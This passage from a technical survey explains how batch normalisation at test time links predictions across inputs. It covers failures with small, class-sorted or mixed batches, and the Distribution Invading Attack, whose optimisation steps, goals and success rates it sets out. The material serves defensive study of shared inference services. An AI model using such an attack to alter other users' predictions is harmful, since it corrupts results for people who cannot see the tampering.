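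*GraphMoco* (2023) applies contrastive learning to computer programs represented as graphs. Its software joins all the graphs in a batch into one large graph before the network processes them. Shuffling at the usual point failed to stop the shortcut, so the method shuffles earlier, when it packs the graphs into batches.

BN's link between inputs can seem to contribute more to training than it does. BYOL, a related method, trains one network to predict another's representation of the same image, without comparing it to keys from other images. Both networks could therefore succeed by giving every image the same representation. Some researchers suggested that BN prevents this by leaking information about the other images in the batch, which would push their representations apart. The evidence at first seemed to support them, because removing BN reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1%, no better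 than guessing.

Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020), in *BYOL works even without batch statistics*, tested the idea by replacing BN with group normalisation and a rescaling of the weights, neither of which uses other images. Accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 74.3% for BN. Even without normalisation during training, better starting values for the scales and shifts gave 65.7%. They concluded that BN mainly compensates for badly scaled starting values. So a network may rely on BN to train well even if it doesn't need the information BN passes between inputs.

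### Speech and reinforcement learning

The shortcut also appears in speech. Rivière, Joulin and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages*, trained a network to predict representations of later moments of speech from earlier ones. BN computed its statistics over past and future moments together, which leaked information about the answer and made training unstable. They replaced it with a normalisation that does not share statistics across the sequence. This and other changes to the network raised accuracy at identifying speech sounds from 65.5% to 68.9%, but the contribution of the normalisation alone is unknown. *Regularizing Contrastive Predictive Coding for Speech Applications* (2023) keeps the replacement for the same reason.

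In *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found a use for sharing across a batch in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. They studied programs that learn to play Atari games by estimating how many points each action will eventually bring. The programs train partly on targets computed from their own estimates for the next moment of play. As a program improves, it reaches new parts of the game, so its stored BN statistics can go out of date even though the game has not changed.

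Adding batch normalisation to C51, one of these methods, cut its average performance over training to 48% of the level without normalisation when the targets were computed with stored statistics. When the targets were computed with the current batch's statistics, performance rose to 154% of that level.

PQN, the other method, plays many copies of a game in parallel. If it uses batch statistics to choose actions, its move in one copy depends on the state of the others. In Pong, the published version with stored statistics played no better than random. With batch statistics for both the actions and the targets, its final score averaged 20.45, where the maximum is 21.

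Sharing may not explain the results, though. When Palenicek and colleagues used stored statistics from only the latest training batch, PQN did about as well on Pong as it did with layer normalisation. Similarly, Nado and colleagues found that statistics from an earlier batch work nearly as well if they come from the right conditions. Over 26 games, PQN's final aggregate score was 4.59 with batch statistics and 4.14 with layer normalisation, but both versions scored about 4.67 with a different training objective.

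Other methods deliberately share statistics during training. *CrossQ* (2019) combines recorded and newly chosen actions into one batch, so that the network that scores them normalises both with the same statistics. *Exploring the robustness of TractOracle methods in RL-based tractography* (2025) describes this technique in work on tracing nerve fibres in brain scans.

Fixed statistics can also be the better choice. In *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026), a program used batch statistics when it updated its network and stored statistics when it acted. The two versions of the network diverged until the program's behaviour collapsed. Training became stable again when BN used fixed ImageNet statistics throughout.

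## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

Test-time BN treats each batch as a fair sample of current conditions. The batch must therefore have enough inputs for an accurate mean and variance, contain the usual mix of classes, and come from a single set of conditions. Ordinary data often break at least one of these requirements. A service may receive only two requests at a time, a motorway camera records mostly cars, and users of one app send photographs from many different phones. The network can then be less accurate with the recomputed statistics than with its training statistics.

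### Very small batches

Small batches give noisy estimates of the mean and variance. They also tend to have an uneven mix of classes by chance. With two equally common classes, a batch of four has a one in eight chance of containing only one class.

In *TTN*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the damage on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, using a Wide ResNet. The table gives error rates in per cent. "Blended" is Schneider and colleagues' mixture of training and test-batch statistics, and TTN is Lim and colleagues' own method.

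| Batch size | Training statistics | Test-time BN | Blended | TTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18.27 | 14.49 | 12.21 | 11.67 |
| 64 | 18.27 | 15.02 | 12.31 | 11.80 |
| 16 | 18.27 | 17.10 | 12.89 | 12.13 |
| 4 | 18.27 | 26.28 | 14.51 | 13.93 |
| 2 | 18.27 | 35.65 | 15.79 | 15.83 |
| 1 | 18.27 | 90.00 | 16.14 | 17.99 |

Test-time BN was more accurate than using the training statistics with batches of 16 images, but less accurate with batches of four. With single images, it did no better than guessing among the ten classes. On CIFAR-100-C, its error rose from 39.25% with batches of 200 to 99.04% with single images, while using the training statistics gave an error of 46.75%.

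Normalising a single image by its own statistics also removes information, in addition to the problem of noise. Every channel's average becomes exactly zero before the learned scale and shift, whatever the image shows, so the average reaching later layers carries no information about how strongly the image activates the channel. A network trained with BN had this information throughout training, so it hasn't learned to work without it as a network trained with instance normalisation has.

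TTN (test-time normalization) blends the training and test-batch statistics using a separate weight $\alpha$ for each channel. The blended mean lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the training mean to the test-batch mean. The blended variance uses the same weight and, as in TaskNorm, also accounts for the distance between the two means. Lim and colleagues choose the weights before deployment. They pass training images and altered copies of them through the network and compare the gradients for each channel's scale and shift. A channel whose gradients differ a lot is sensitive to changed conditions, so it starts with a large $\alpha$. They then fine-tune the $\alpha$ values on altered, labelled training images, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

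These weights stay the same for every batch size, whereas Schneider and colleagues' rule gives the test statistics less weight as the batch shrinks. The fixed weights may explain why TTN did worse than simple blending on single images. On CIFAR-100-C, TTN's error in that setting was 57.71%, worse than with no adaptation, while blending's was 44.01%.

Tent has the same weakness, mostly because of its normalisation statistics rather than its weight updates. With batches of four on CIFAR-10-C, Tent's error was 25.61%, close to that of test-time BN. When Lim and colleagues combined Tent with TTN's statistics, the error fell to 13.95%.

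Estimates from small samples can also be consistently too high or too low. Mehrbod and colleagues, whose method maps activations by rank, compared batches of 128 with a sample of 10,000. The smallest activation in a batch was usually too high and the largest too low, because a small sample rarely contains the extremes. They estimate the training extremes by averaging over 1,000 batches of 100, so that the training and test values have a similar bias.

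### Batches with only a few classes

A large batch can have precise statistics that still mislead, if its mix of classes differs from that of the training data. Suppose a channel responds more strongly to dogs than to cats. Dog activations average 6, cat activations average 2, and the standard deviation within each class is 1. If dogs make up a share $q$ of the batch, then

$$\mu = 2 + 4q, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 + 16\,q(1-q) .$$

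The table shows how the normalised values of three animals change with $q$. The weather, the camera and the animals themselves stay the same.

| Share of dogs | Mean | Standard deviation | Typical dog (6) | Less typical dog (5.5) | Typical cat (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2.236 | 0.894 | 0.671 | −0.894 |
| 70% | 4.8 | 2.088 | 0.575 | 0.335 | −1.341 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 1.562 | 0.256 | −0.064 | −2.305 |
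| 100% | 6 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | (no cats) |

In a balanced batch, both dogs have clearly positive values. When 90% of the batch are dogs, the less typical dog's value becomes negative, and a ReLU sets it to zero. In a batch of only dogs, the average dog has a value of 0, so the channel distinguishes strong dog activations from weak ones but no longer indicates that the animals are dogs. With training statistics from a balanced dataset, the less typical dog would have a value of 0.671 in every batch.

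The layer cannot avoid this because it uses only the batch's mean and variance, which are 5.6 and 2.44 for the 90% batch. A balanced batch would have almost the same statistics if fog turned every activation $x$ into $0.7x+2.8$. The layer removes the change in both cases, which is correct for fog but wrong when the change comes from the proportion of dogs. A larger batch helps only if it also brings in the missing classes.

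Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) showed the extreme case on CIFAR-10 in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. When they computed the statistics from images of one class, the network did very badly on that class, as in the example where a batch of dogs makes the dogs hard to recognise.

Sorting a test set by class has a similar effect. Gong and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 the most severely corrupted ImageNet-C images in batches of 64. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a sorted batch covers two or three of the 1,000 classes. Test-time BN's error was 76.0% in random order and 96.9% in sorted order. Without adaptation, the error was 86.1% in either order.

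Vianna and colleagues' remedy is to recompute the statistics only in channels that carry little information about the class. After training, they pass labelled images of one class at a time through the network and measure how far each channel's statistics move:

$$d_c^2 = (\mu_s-\mu_c)^2 + (\sigma_s-\sigma_c)^2 ,$$

where $\mu_c,\sigma_c$ come from class $c$ alone. In the example, $d_c^2$ is 5.53 for each of the two classes, so the channel has a high total score and should keep its training statistics. A channel that responds equally to both classes scores 0 and can safely adapt.

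They also found that later layers are more sensitive to the mix of classes. The share of channels that keep their training statistics therefore rises steadily from none in the first BN layer to all in the last. The network classifies the batch once and uses those predictions to estimate the class proportions. It then recalculates the channel scores, weighted by these proportions, and classifies the batch again.

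A medical test by Vianna and colleagues shows how a change of class mix can accompany a real shift. They trained a network to detect fatty liver in 7,529 ultrasound images from seven machines, then tested it on 550 images from a different machine at another hospital. Fatty livers made up 84% of the training images and 69% of the test images. Statistics recomputed from the test images would correct for the new machine but also, wrongly, for the smaller share of fatty livers. They report that selective adaptation did about as well as existing techniques on balanced data and better on imbalanced data in the three tasks they tried (this one, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C).

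### Video and other time-ordered streams

In a stream, each batch may lack most classes even if the whole stream is balanced. Gong and colleagues tested this by reordering CIFAR-10-C so that images of the same class tended to arrive together. They also used three datasets with a natural order. The table includes two of these, KITTI driving scenes with artificial rain and HARTH, which contains readings from motion sensors that people wore during daily activities. Error rates are in per cent.

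| Method | CIFAR-10-C, random order | CIFAR-10-C, similar images together | KITTI with rain | HARTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3 | 42.3 | 12.3 | 62.6 |
| Test-time BN | 21.6 | 73.4 | 35.4 | 68.6 |
| ONDA (moving average) | 21.7 | 63.6 | 26.3 | 69.3 |
| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 39.6 | 64.1 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 75.5 | 35.4 | 68.7 |
| LAME | 44.1 | 36.2 | 11.3 | 61.0 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 10.9 | 51.0 |

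Test-time BN halved the error on CIFAR-10-C, but changing only the order of the images made it raise the error by 31 points instead. On the driving scenes it nearly tripled the error. ONDA's moving average, which covers several batches, reduced the damage on both but was still far worse than leaving the network unchanged. Larger batches also helped, since they are more likely to contain a balanced sample, but they take longer to fill.

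NOTE, which classifies each input separately and learns from a class-balanced memory, was the only method to do well in both orders. Its normalisation layer alone, without the memory or any updates, had the same 24.6% error in both orders, because no information passed between images. In random order the memory is unnecessary, and NOTE's error without it was 17.6%. NOTE's advantage over no adaptation is clear on HARTH but not on the driving scenes, where results varied by two to four points between runs.

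LAME leaves the network and its training statistics alone and corrects only the predicted probabilities. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, designed it for streams in which neighbouring inputs often share a class. If $q_{ik}$ is the network's probability that input $i$ belongs to class $k$, LAME repeats the update

$$z_{ik} \leftarrow \frac{q_{ik}\,\exp\!\left(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk}\right)}{\sum_{k'} q_{ik'}\,\exp\!\left(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk'}\right)}$$

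until the corrected probabilities $z$ settle. The weight $w_{ij}$ is high when the network represents inputs $i$ and $j$ similarly.

Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". Its one close neighbour, with a weight of 1, has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. With the neighbour's probabilities held fixed, one LAME update raises the image's probability for "cat" to 0.65, which changes its label. So under LAME one input can change another's prediction even though no BN layer uses test-batch statistics, but this influence doesn't carry over to later batches.

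LAME also depends on input order, but in the opposite direction from test-time BN. In the table, it lowered the error when similar images arrived together and slightly raised it in random order, where neighbours are less likely to share a class. Boudiaf and colleagues found the same pattern. In their tests, LAME raised accuracy by 6.7 points on average in three streams of related inputs, two of them video, but lowered it by up to about half a point in random streams with balanced classes. Across all seven of their scenarios, a ResNet-50 averaged 52.07% accuracy without adaptation, 49.31% with new BN statistics, 49.74% with Tent and 55.70% with LAME.

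ROID, a later method, also corrects the predictions. According to the survey *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), it averages the predicted probabilities over the batch to estimate how common each class currently is, then smooths the estimate:

$$\bar p = \frac{\hat p + \gamma}{1+\gamma N_c} .$$

Here $\hat p$ is the batch average for a class, $N_c$ is the number of classes, and $\gamma$ controls the smoothing. With $\gamma=0$ the estimate is the batch average, and with a large $\gamma$ every class gets nearly the same value. ROID smooths more when the batch looks balanced, so that small chance differences do not lead it to favour a class. This correction also makes each prediction depend on the rest of the batch.

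When a method updates weights as well as statistics, a class-ordered stream can damage the network without any obvious sign. In an example from Boudiaf and colleagues, the first two batches contain only one class, and Tent becomes more confident by moving the boundary between classes away from those inputs. The boundary may move past the second class before any of its inputs arrive, and the network then classifies those inputs as the first class.

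They ran such a stream with three learning rates. Accuracy collapsed with two of them, but the entropy that Tent minimises was no guide to which two, so an operator without labels would have seen nothing wrong. SAR's automatic reset relies on entropy, but it triggers only at extremely low values, so it may miss a gradual decline.

### Statistics from the wrong conditions

Stored statistics can fail even when the batch is large and balanced. Wu and Johnson recomputed the statistics of one trained ResNet-50 from different sets of images. For each corruption, they used 1,000 images at medium severity and tested on the rest.

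| Images classified | Source of the statistics | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean training images | 23.4 |
| Clean | Low-contrast images | 39.7 |
| Low contrast | Clean training images | 40.8 |
| Low contrast | Low-contrast images | 33.1 |
| Gaussian noise | Clean training images | 64.4 |
| Gaussian noise | Images with Gaussian noise | 52.5 |

Using statistics from low-contrast images on clean images raised the error by 16.3 points, with no change to the weights or the images. If low contrast halves a channel's spread, normalising clean images by that smaller spread makes their values twice as large as those the later layers were trained on. A system that adapts to a dirty lens and then keeps those statistics could have the same problem once somebody cleans the lens.

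Recomputing the statistics can increase the error even when they come from the same images the model is tested on. When Wu and Johnson recomputed them from the clean validation images, the error was 23.8%, slightly worse than with the training statistics. They suspect that small differences in image processing between training and testing are responsible.

### Batches that mix several conditions

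Test-batch statistics can still do better than training statistics when a batch contains many types of corruption. Nado and colleagues mixed up to 19 types in batches of 500 and found an advantage on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, though it was smaller than with a single corruption. They mainly measured calibration in this experiment, which is the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

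Both findings can hold because the model already had the right statistics for Wu and Johnson's clean images, so any others were likely to be worse. Nado and colleagues used corrupted images, for which the model started with the wrong statistics, and even an imperfect average could be an improvement.

To see this in one channel, suppose a batch has equal numbers of images from $K$ conditions, and condition $k$ moves the channel's mean by $m_k$ from its training value. With $\bar m$ for the average of these movements, the average squared error of the training mean is

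$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k m_k^2 \;=\; \bar m^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (m_k-\bar m)^2 .$$

Using the batch mean removes the first term on the right and leaves the second. On average, the mean of a large mixed batch is therefore at least as close to the true means as the training mean is. It corrects only for the shift that the conditions share, so it brings no improvement when some conditions raise the mean and others lower it by the same amount.

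An improvement on average can still harm one group. Suppose a batch is split equally between three conditions that move the mean by 0 (clean images), 1 and 2 standard deviations. Using the batch mean instead of the training mean lowers the average squared error from 1.67 to 0.67, but raises it from 0 to 1 for the clean images. Like Wu and Johnson's clean images, they are normalised with statistics that mostly describe other images.

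The formula covers only the mean of one channel and does not predict how many labels will be correct. Accuracy may benefit less than calibration, since Schneider and colleagues found almost no gain when they shuffled all the ImageNet-C corruptions together.

Weight updates can make mixed batches much more harmful. Niu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with BN on a shuffled mixture of 750,000 images with 15 corruptions at the highest severity. Its accuracy was 18.0% without adaptation, 2.3% with Tent and 26.8% with EATA. Both methods normalised the same kind of mixed batches with shared statistics, so shared statistics alone cannot explain Tent's failure. Unlike Tent, EATA filters the inputs that contribute to its updates and limits how far the weights drift. At medium severity, accuracy was 39.7% without adaptation, 41.1% with Tent and 52.6% with EATA.

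Computing separate statistics for each condition works only if the network's training prepared it for them. Wu and Johnson showed this with the object detector RetinaNet, whose final layers process five versions of each image's features at different scales. Average precision was 39.1 out of 100 when they normalised all five together in both training and testing, and the same when they normalised each separately in both. It fell to 2.1 when they normalised the five together in training but separately in testing.

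### A recent comparison

The 2025 paper on SAR², which extends SAR, compares newer methods on a stream sorted strictly by class. The table gives average percentage accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity. DeYO and ReCAP are recent methods related to Tent that also select which inputs may change the weights.

| Method | ResNet-50 with BN | ResNet-50 with group normalisation | Vision transformer with layer normalisation |
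|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| MEMO | 24.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 |
| Tent | 2.1 | 22.0 | 47.3 |
| EATA | 0.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 |
| SAR | not tested | 37.2 | 58.0 |
| ROID | not tested | 39.5 | 54.8 |
| DeYO | not tested | 43.9 | 62.3 |
| ReCAP | not tested | 45.8 | 63.0 |
| SAR² | not tested | 51.7 | 64.6 |

EATA had coped with mixed corruptions on the BN network but failed here, so a method that handles one kind of difficult stream may not handle another. MEMO, which resets after each image, scored between 23.9% and 24.1% on the BN network whether the images arrived sorted by class, mixed or one at a time.

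SAR² led on both of the other networks. It keeps SAR's filtering and also discourages the network from developing internal representations that favour one class, which roughly doubles the running time. But Niu and colleagues tested the five best methods only on networks without BN, so the progress since Tent comes largely from avoiding batch statistics rather than from making them reliable on class-ordered data.

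### What a reported accuracy describes

With fixed statistics, a network's accuracy on a test set depends only on the network and the images, but with test-time BN it also depends on how the software groups the images. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the same network had an error of 14.49% or 90.00% on the same images, depending on the batch size. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, changing only the order of the images raised the error from 21.6% to 73.4%. A published figure therefore describes the network together with its batching rule, and someone who deploys the network with a different rule should not expect the same accuracy.

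A useful test report would state the batch size, the order of the inputs, the mix of classes and conditions within a batch, and when the system resets, because even small details can affect the results. For example, when 10,000 images are split into batches of 64, the last batch has only 16 images, so its statistics are noisier than those of the other batches.

The margin of error for measured accuracy may also change, because the usual calculation assumes independent predictions and predictions in the same batch share statistics. Nado and colleagues expect the effect to be modest when batches are small relative to the test set. They conjecture that in the worst case the margin depends on the number of batches rather than the number of images. For a network with 80% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points if the predictions are independent. If all the predictions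 in a batch of 500 were right or wrong together, there would be only 20 independent results and the standard error would be 8.9 points. The standard error for real batches should be much closer to 0.4 points. Repeating the test with several random groupings would show how much the score varies and how many images change label.

Tuning adds to the problem because settings that suit one scenario can fail in another. Boudiaf and colleagues chose Tent's settings, such as the learning rate, for one of 12 validation scenarios and then applied them to the others. In the worst combination, accuracy fell 66 points below that of the unadapted network. Settings can also fail on another version of the same network. With settings tuned on the original release of ResNet-50, Tent averaged 49.74% accuracy over the seven test scenarios. The same settings gave 28.54% on the version distributed with PyTorch's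 image library, although that version was slightly more accurate without adaptation.

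## How can an attacker change other users' predictions through a shared batch?

An attacker who can add inputs to a batch can design them to change the prediction for another user's input. In 2023, Wu and colleagues introduced one of the first attacks of this kind, the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA). They tested it on a ResNet-50 that used test-time BN and classified images in batches of 200. With ten malicious images in the batch, the network gave an unaltered image the wrong label the attacker had chosen in 373 of 375 trials.

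### Adversarial examples and data poisoning

Most research on attacking image classifiers concerns two other methods, adversarial examples and data poisoning. An attacker makes an adversarial example by altering an image slightly so that the network misclassifies that same image. In data poisoning, the attacker plants altered examples in the training data so that the network learns to make mistakes.

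Let $x$ be the victim's image, $D$ the training data, $B$ the batch in which $x$ arrives, and $\delta$ the attacker's change. The three attacks alter the classifier's calculation in different places:

$$\underbrace{f(x+\delta;\ \theta)}_{\text{adversarial example}} \qquad \underbrace{f\big(x;\ \theta(D+\delta)\big)}_{\text{data poisoning}} \qquad \underbrace{f\big(x;\ \theta(B+\delta)\big)}_{\text{DIA}}$$

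In DIA, $\delta$ affects only the attacker's own images in the batch. Protecting users' images from tampering can prevent adversarial examples, and getting training data from a reliable source and keeping them secure can prevent poisoning, but neither of these common precautions stops DIA. The attacker only needs a way to submit images to the same service. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes the attack easier to carry out, because operators are less likely to monitor incoming test data.

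The attack has no effect on a network with fixed weights and training statistics.

Later papers, such as *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), call this kind of attack test-time poisoning. The name suits methods that update weights, because they train on the malicious inputs, but it fits plain test-time BN less well.

### What the attacker knows and controls

The usual setting is a shared service that puts several users' inputs into one batch, adapts to the batch and returns a prediction for each input. Wu and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knows the network's current weights, including any changes made while adapting to earlier batches. The attacker can also read the other images in the batch but cannot alter them.

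The attacker controls a few images in the batch and can set their pixels to any valid values. The attacker has no access to the training data or training process and, in most of the experiments, does not need to know which adaptation method the service uses.

An attacker could have difficulty reading the other images in time, because the attack takes hundreds of rounds of computation on the whole batch and the services that Nado and colleagues had in mind hold a batch for only a few milliseconds. The attack would be more practical where an operator collects inputs and processes them later. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* calls it unrealistic to assume either that an attacker knows the current weights or that they can see other users' inputs, and researchers have since tested weaker attackers.

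### Building the malicious images

The attacker looks for malicious images $X_{\text{mal}}$ that make the network give a targeted image $x_{\text{tgt}}$ the wrong label $y_{\text{wrong}}$:

$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_{\text{tgt}};\ \theta_S',\ \theta_W^*,\ \theta_F),\ y_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta_S' = \{\mu(B),\ \sigma^2(B)\}, \qquad \theta_W^* = \arg\min_{\theta_W}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TTA}}(B;\ \theta_S',\ \theta_W,\ \theta_F).$$

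Here $\theta_S'$ are the BN statistics of the batch, $\theta_W$ are the weights the adaptation method updates, and $\theta_F$ are the fixed weights. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log of the network's probability for the wrong label, so it falls as that label becomes more likely. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TTA}}$ is the quantity the adaptation method minimises, such as the entropy in Tent.

The attacker must solve one minimisation problem that contains another. To evaluate a set of malicious images, the attacker must first work out how the service would adapt to them. The statistics are easy to handle because they are averages over the batch and standard software can compute how they depend on each pixel. The weight update is harder because it comes from a gradient, which the attacker would have to differentiate again.

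Wu and colleagues avoided this by treating the weights as unchanged, $\theta_W^* \approx \theta_W$. The approximation is reasonable because most adaptation methods take only one small step per batch. The attacker then has a single minimisation to solve, in which the malicious images affect the targeted image only through the statistics. The approximation also makes the attack independent of the adaptation method and, as described earlier, hardly changes the success rate.

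The attacker then repeats four steps:

1. Combine the current malicious images with the rest of the batch, and recompute the statistics in every BN layer.
2. Classify the targeted image with these statistics and compute the loss.
3. Calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel of the malicious images would reduce the loss.
4. Move each pixel by 1/255 in that direction, keeping it between 0 and 1.

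Wu and colleagues used 500 rounds of projected gradient descent, which is also a standard way to make adversarial examples. A pixel can cross its whole range in 255 rounds, so the final images may look nothing like the starting ones. A different optimisation method gave almost the same results (92.93% success compared with 92.80% in one comparison), so a poor search probably doesn't limit the attack.

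In the earlier batch of four activations (0, 1, 2 and 3), an attacker who controls the fourth input would only have to raise its activation from 3 to 3.9 to change the third input's label from "dog" to "cat". The third input's "dog" score would fall to 0.19, just below its fixed "cat" score of 0.2.

### Three goals

The attacker can pursue different goals by changing the loss. In the table, $X_{\text{ben}}$ are the benign images, $X_{\text{rest}}$ are the benign images other than the target, and $y$ are their correct labels.

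| Attack | Goal | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Give one image a chosen wrong label | $\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{tgt}},\, y_{\text{wrong}})$ |
| Indiscriminate | Cause as many errors as possible | $-\mathcal{L}(X_{\text{ben}},\, y)$ |
| Stealthy targeted | Give one image a chosen wrong label and keep the others accurate | $\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{tgt}},\, y_{\text{wrong}}) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}(X_{\text{rest}},\, y)$ |

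The weight $\omega$ sets how much importance the attacker gives the other images. The last two goals require the correct labels of other users' images, which the service itself does not have. An attacker might have to label the images by hand or rely on the network's predictions.

### One image, one chosen label

Wu and colleagues attacked six methods: test-time BN, Tent, and four methods that treat the network's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, as correct when updating the weights. They left out methods that adapt to one image at a time.

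The experiments used a ResNet-26 for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C, with medium corruption (severity 3) and batches of 200 images. Each batch was one trial, with a target image and a wrong label chosen at random. There were 750 trials on each CIFAR benchmark and 375 on ImageNet-C. The results are from 2023 and come from standard research networks and benchmark images, not a live service.

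The table gives the attack success rate in per cent. The last column covers the four pseudo-label methods.

| Benchmark | Malicious images | Test-time BN | Tent | Pseudo-label methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 80.80 | 75.73 | 57.87–69.87 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 99.47 | 98.67 | 92.80–96.53 |
| ImageNet-C | 20 (10%) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 25.87 | 23.20 | 23.20–25.33 |
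| CIFAR-10-C | 20 (10%) | 55.47 | 45.73 | 45.73–49.47 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 92.80 | 83.87 | 82.93–86.93 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 (5%) | 46.80 | 26.40 | 26.13–32.13 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 (10%) | 93.73 | 72.80 | 71.60–87.33 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 (20%) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.87–100.00 |

Ordinary mistakes explain very little of the attack's success. Without an attack, test-time BN misclassified 10.73% of the CIFAR-10-C images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the attacker's chosen label would appear in about 1% of trials.

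With test-time BN, the attack's success rate came close to 100% with 16 malicious images on ImageNet-C, 32 on CIFAR-100-C and 64 on CIFAR-10-C. The two CIFAR benchmarks have images of the same size, and the networks had the same design, so the difference between the two results probably comes from the number of classes. On CIFAR-100-C, which has a hundred classes, the network makes more errors (34.52% without an attack), and the gap between its top two scores is likely to be narrower. ImageNet-C has a thousand classes, and its images are also larger, which gives the attacker 150,528 numbers to adjust in each one, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR image.

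The share of malicious images matters more than their number, as the influence formula predicts for inputs that all push the same way. Wu and colleagues kept the share at 10% and varied the batch size from 10 to 200, so the attacker controlled between 1 and 20 images. Against test-time BN, the attack's success rate stayed between 55% and 61% on CIFAR-10-C and at almost 100% on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-100-C, it rose from 75.25% with batches of 10 to 93.73% with batches of 200.

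Park and colleagues repeated the attack at the highest severity with 100 rounds instead of 500. Against test-time BN, it succeeded in 97.78% of trials on ImageNet-C with 20 malicious images in a batch of 200. With 40, it succeeded in 83.91% on CIFAR-10-C and 91.78% on CIFAR-100-C. These rates are somewhat lower than Wu and colleagues found, perhaps because the search was shorter.

### Statistics or weight updates?

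The attacker designs the malicious images only for their effect on the statistics, but they work almost as well against methods that also update weights. With ten malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded in 373 trials against test-time BN and 370 against Tent, so Tent's weight update does little to undo the attack.

Tent was harder to attack than test-time BN on CIFAR-100-C, where 20 malicious images succeeded in 72.80% of trials against Tent and 93.73% against test-time BN. The attack ignored Tent's weight update, but this does not explain the gap, because an attack that accounted for the update succeeded in only 72.27% of trials.

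The updates from earlier batches are a more likely explanation. In these experiments, each method carried its updated weights into the next trial, so the network had usually adapted to many batches before the attacker targeted it. Such a network tends to be more accurate and more confident, which makes its predictions harder to change. The results for ImageNet-C fit this explanation. The table lists the six methods from highest to lowest ordinary error, in per cent.

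| Method | Error without an attack | Attack success with 5 malicious images |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time BN | 47.79 | 80.80 |
| Tent | 45.45 | 75.73 |
| Hard pseudo-labels | 43.42 | 69.87 |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 42.93 | 66.40 |
| Soft pseudo-labels | 41.86 | 62.67 |
| Conjugate pseudo-labels | 41.50 | 57.87 |

The order is the same in both columns, but accuracy cannot fully explain it. On CIFAR-10-C, all six methods had ordinary error rates between about 10% and 12%, yet with 40 malicious images, attacks on test-time BN still succeeded 6 to 10 percentage points more often than attacks on the others. Confidence may explain that difference, since Tent and the pseudo-label methods train the network to be more confident in its predictions even when the labels stay the same.

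Filtering the weight update did not reliably stop the attack either. Wu and colleagues tested ETA, which uses EATA's filters without its penalty on drifting weights. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images succeeded in 81.60% of trials against ETA, compared with 98.67% against Tent. Twenty images raised the success rate against ETA to 99.47%. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious images succeeded more often against ETA (89.87%) than against Tent (83.87%).

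Reducing the current batch's weight in the statistics had a much larger effect. Park and colleagues attacked one method that normalises with a moving average in which the current batch has a weight of 20%. The attack's success rate against this method on ImageNet-C was 11.02%, compared with 97.78% against test-time BN. This is further evidence that the attack works mainly through the statistics. But these experiments used small weight updates and malicious images designed to affect the current batch, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who tries to damage the weights gradually over many batches.

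### Errors across the whole batch

With the indiscriminate attack, 20 malicious images in a batch of 200 raised test-time BN's error on benign ImageNet-C images from 47.79% to 79.03%. That is about 56 more errors among the 180 benign images, or nearly three per malicious image. Tent's error rose from 45.45% to 75.01%.

Under attack, a network that adapts can do worse than one that never does. When it kept its training statistics, the same ResNet-50 misclassified about 60% of the ImageNet-C images in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Five malicious images raised test-time BN's error to 57.42%, which removed most of the benefit of adapting, and ten raised it to 67.18%.

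The CIFAR benchmarks again required more malicious images. With 40 of them, test-time BN's error rose from 10.73% to 28.02% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.52% to 58.41% on CIFAR-100-C. Despite these smaller changes, the networks are still vulnerable to a targeted attack. The same number of malicious images gave a single target the chosen label in at least 92.80% of trials on both benchmarks, since changing one prediction through the shared statistics is easier than changing 160 different ones.

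### Leaving the other predictions intact

A targeted attack can also change predictions the attacker doesn't care about. Nguyen and Nguyen point out that pushing some inputs towards a label also moves similar inputs towards it, so the label may appear suspiciously often. An operator could notice this even without knowing any correct labels.

The stealthy attack reduces such side effects. Wu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images and test-time BN. With $\omega=0.1$, accuracy on the other benign images fell by only about 2 percentage points, and the targeted image received the chosen label in more than 75% of trials. The success rate was generally about 10 points lower than the ordinary targeted attack's, but the drop was much larger for the Wide ResNet, one of the three networks they tested.

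An operator who monitors only overall accuracy on a labelled sample could easily miss the attack, because a drop of 2 points in a batch of 200 is about four extra errors, which is well within the normal variation between batches.

### Other networks and tasks

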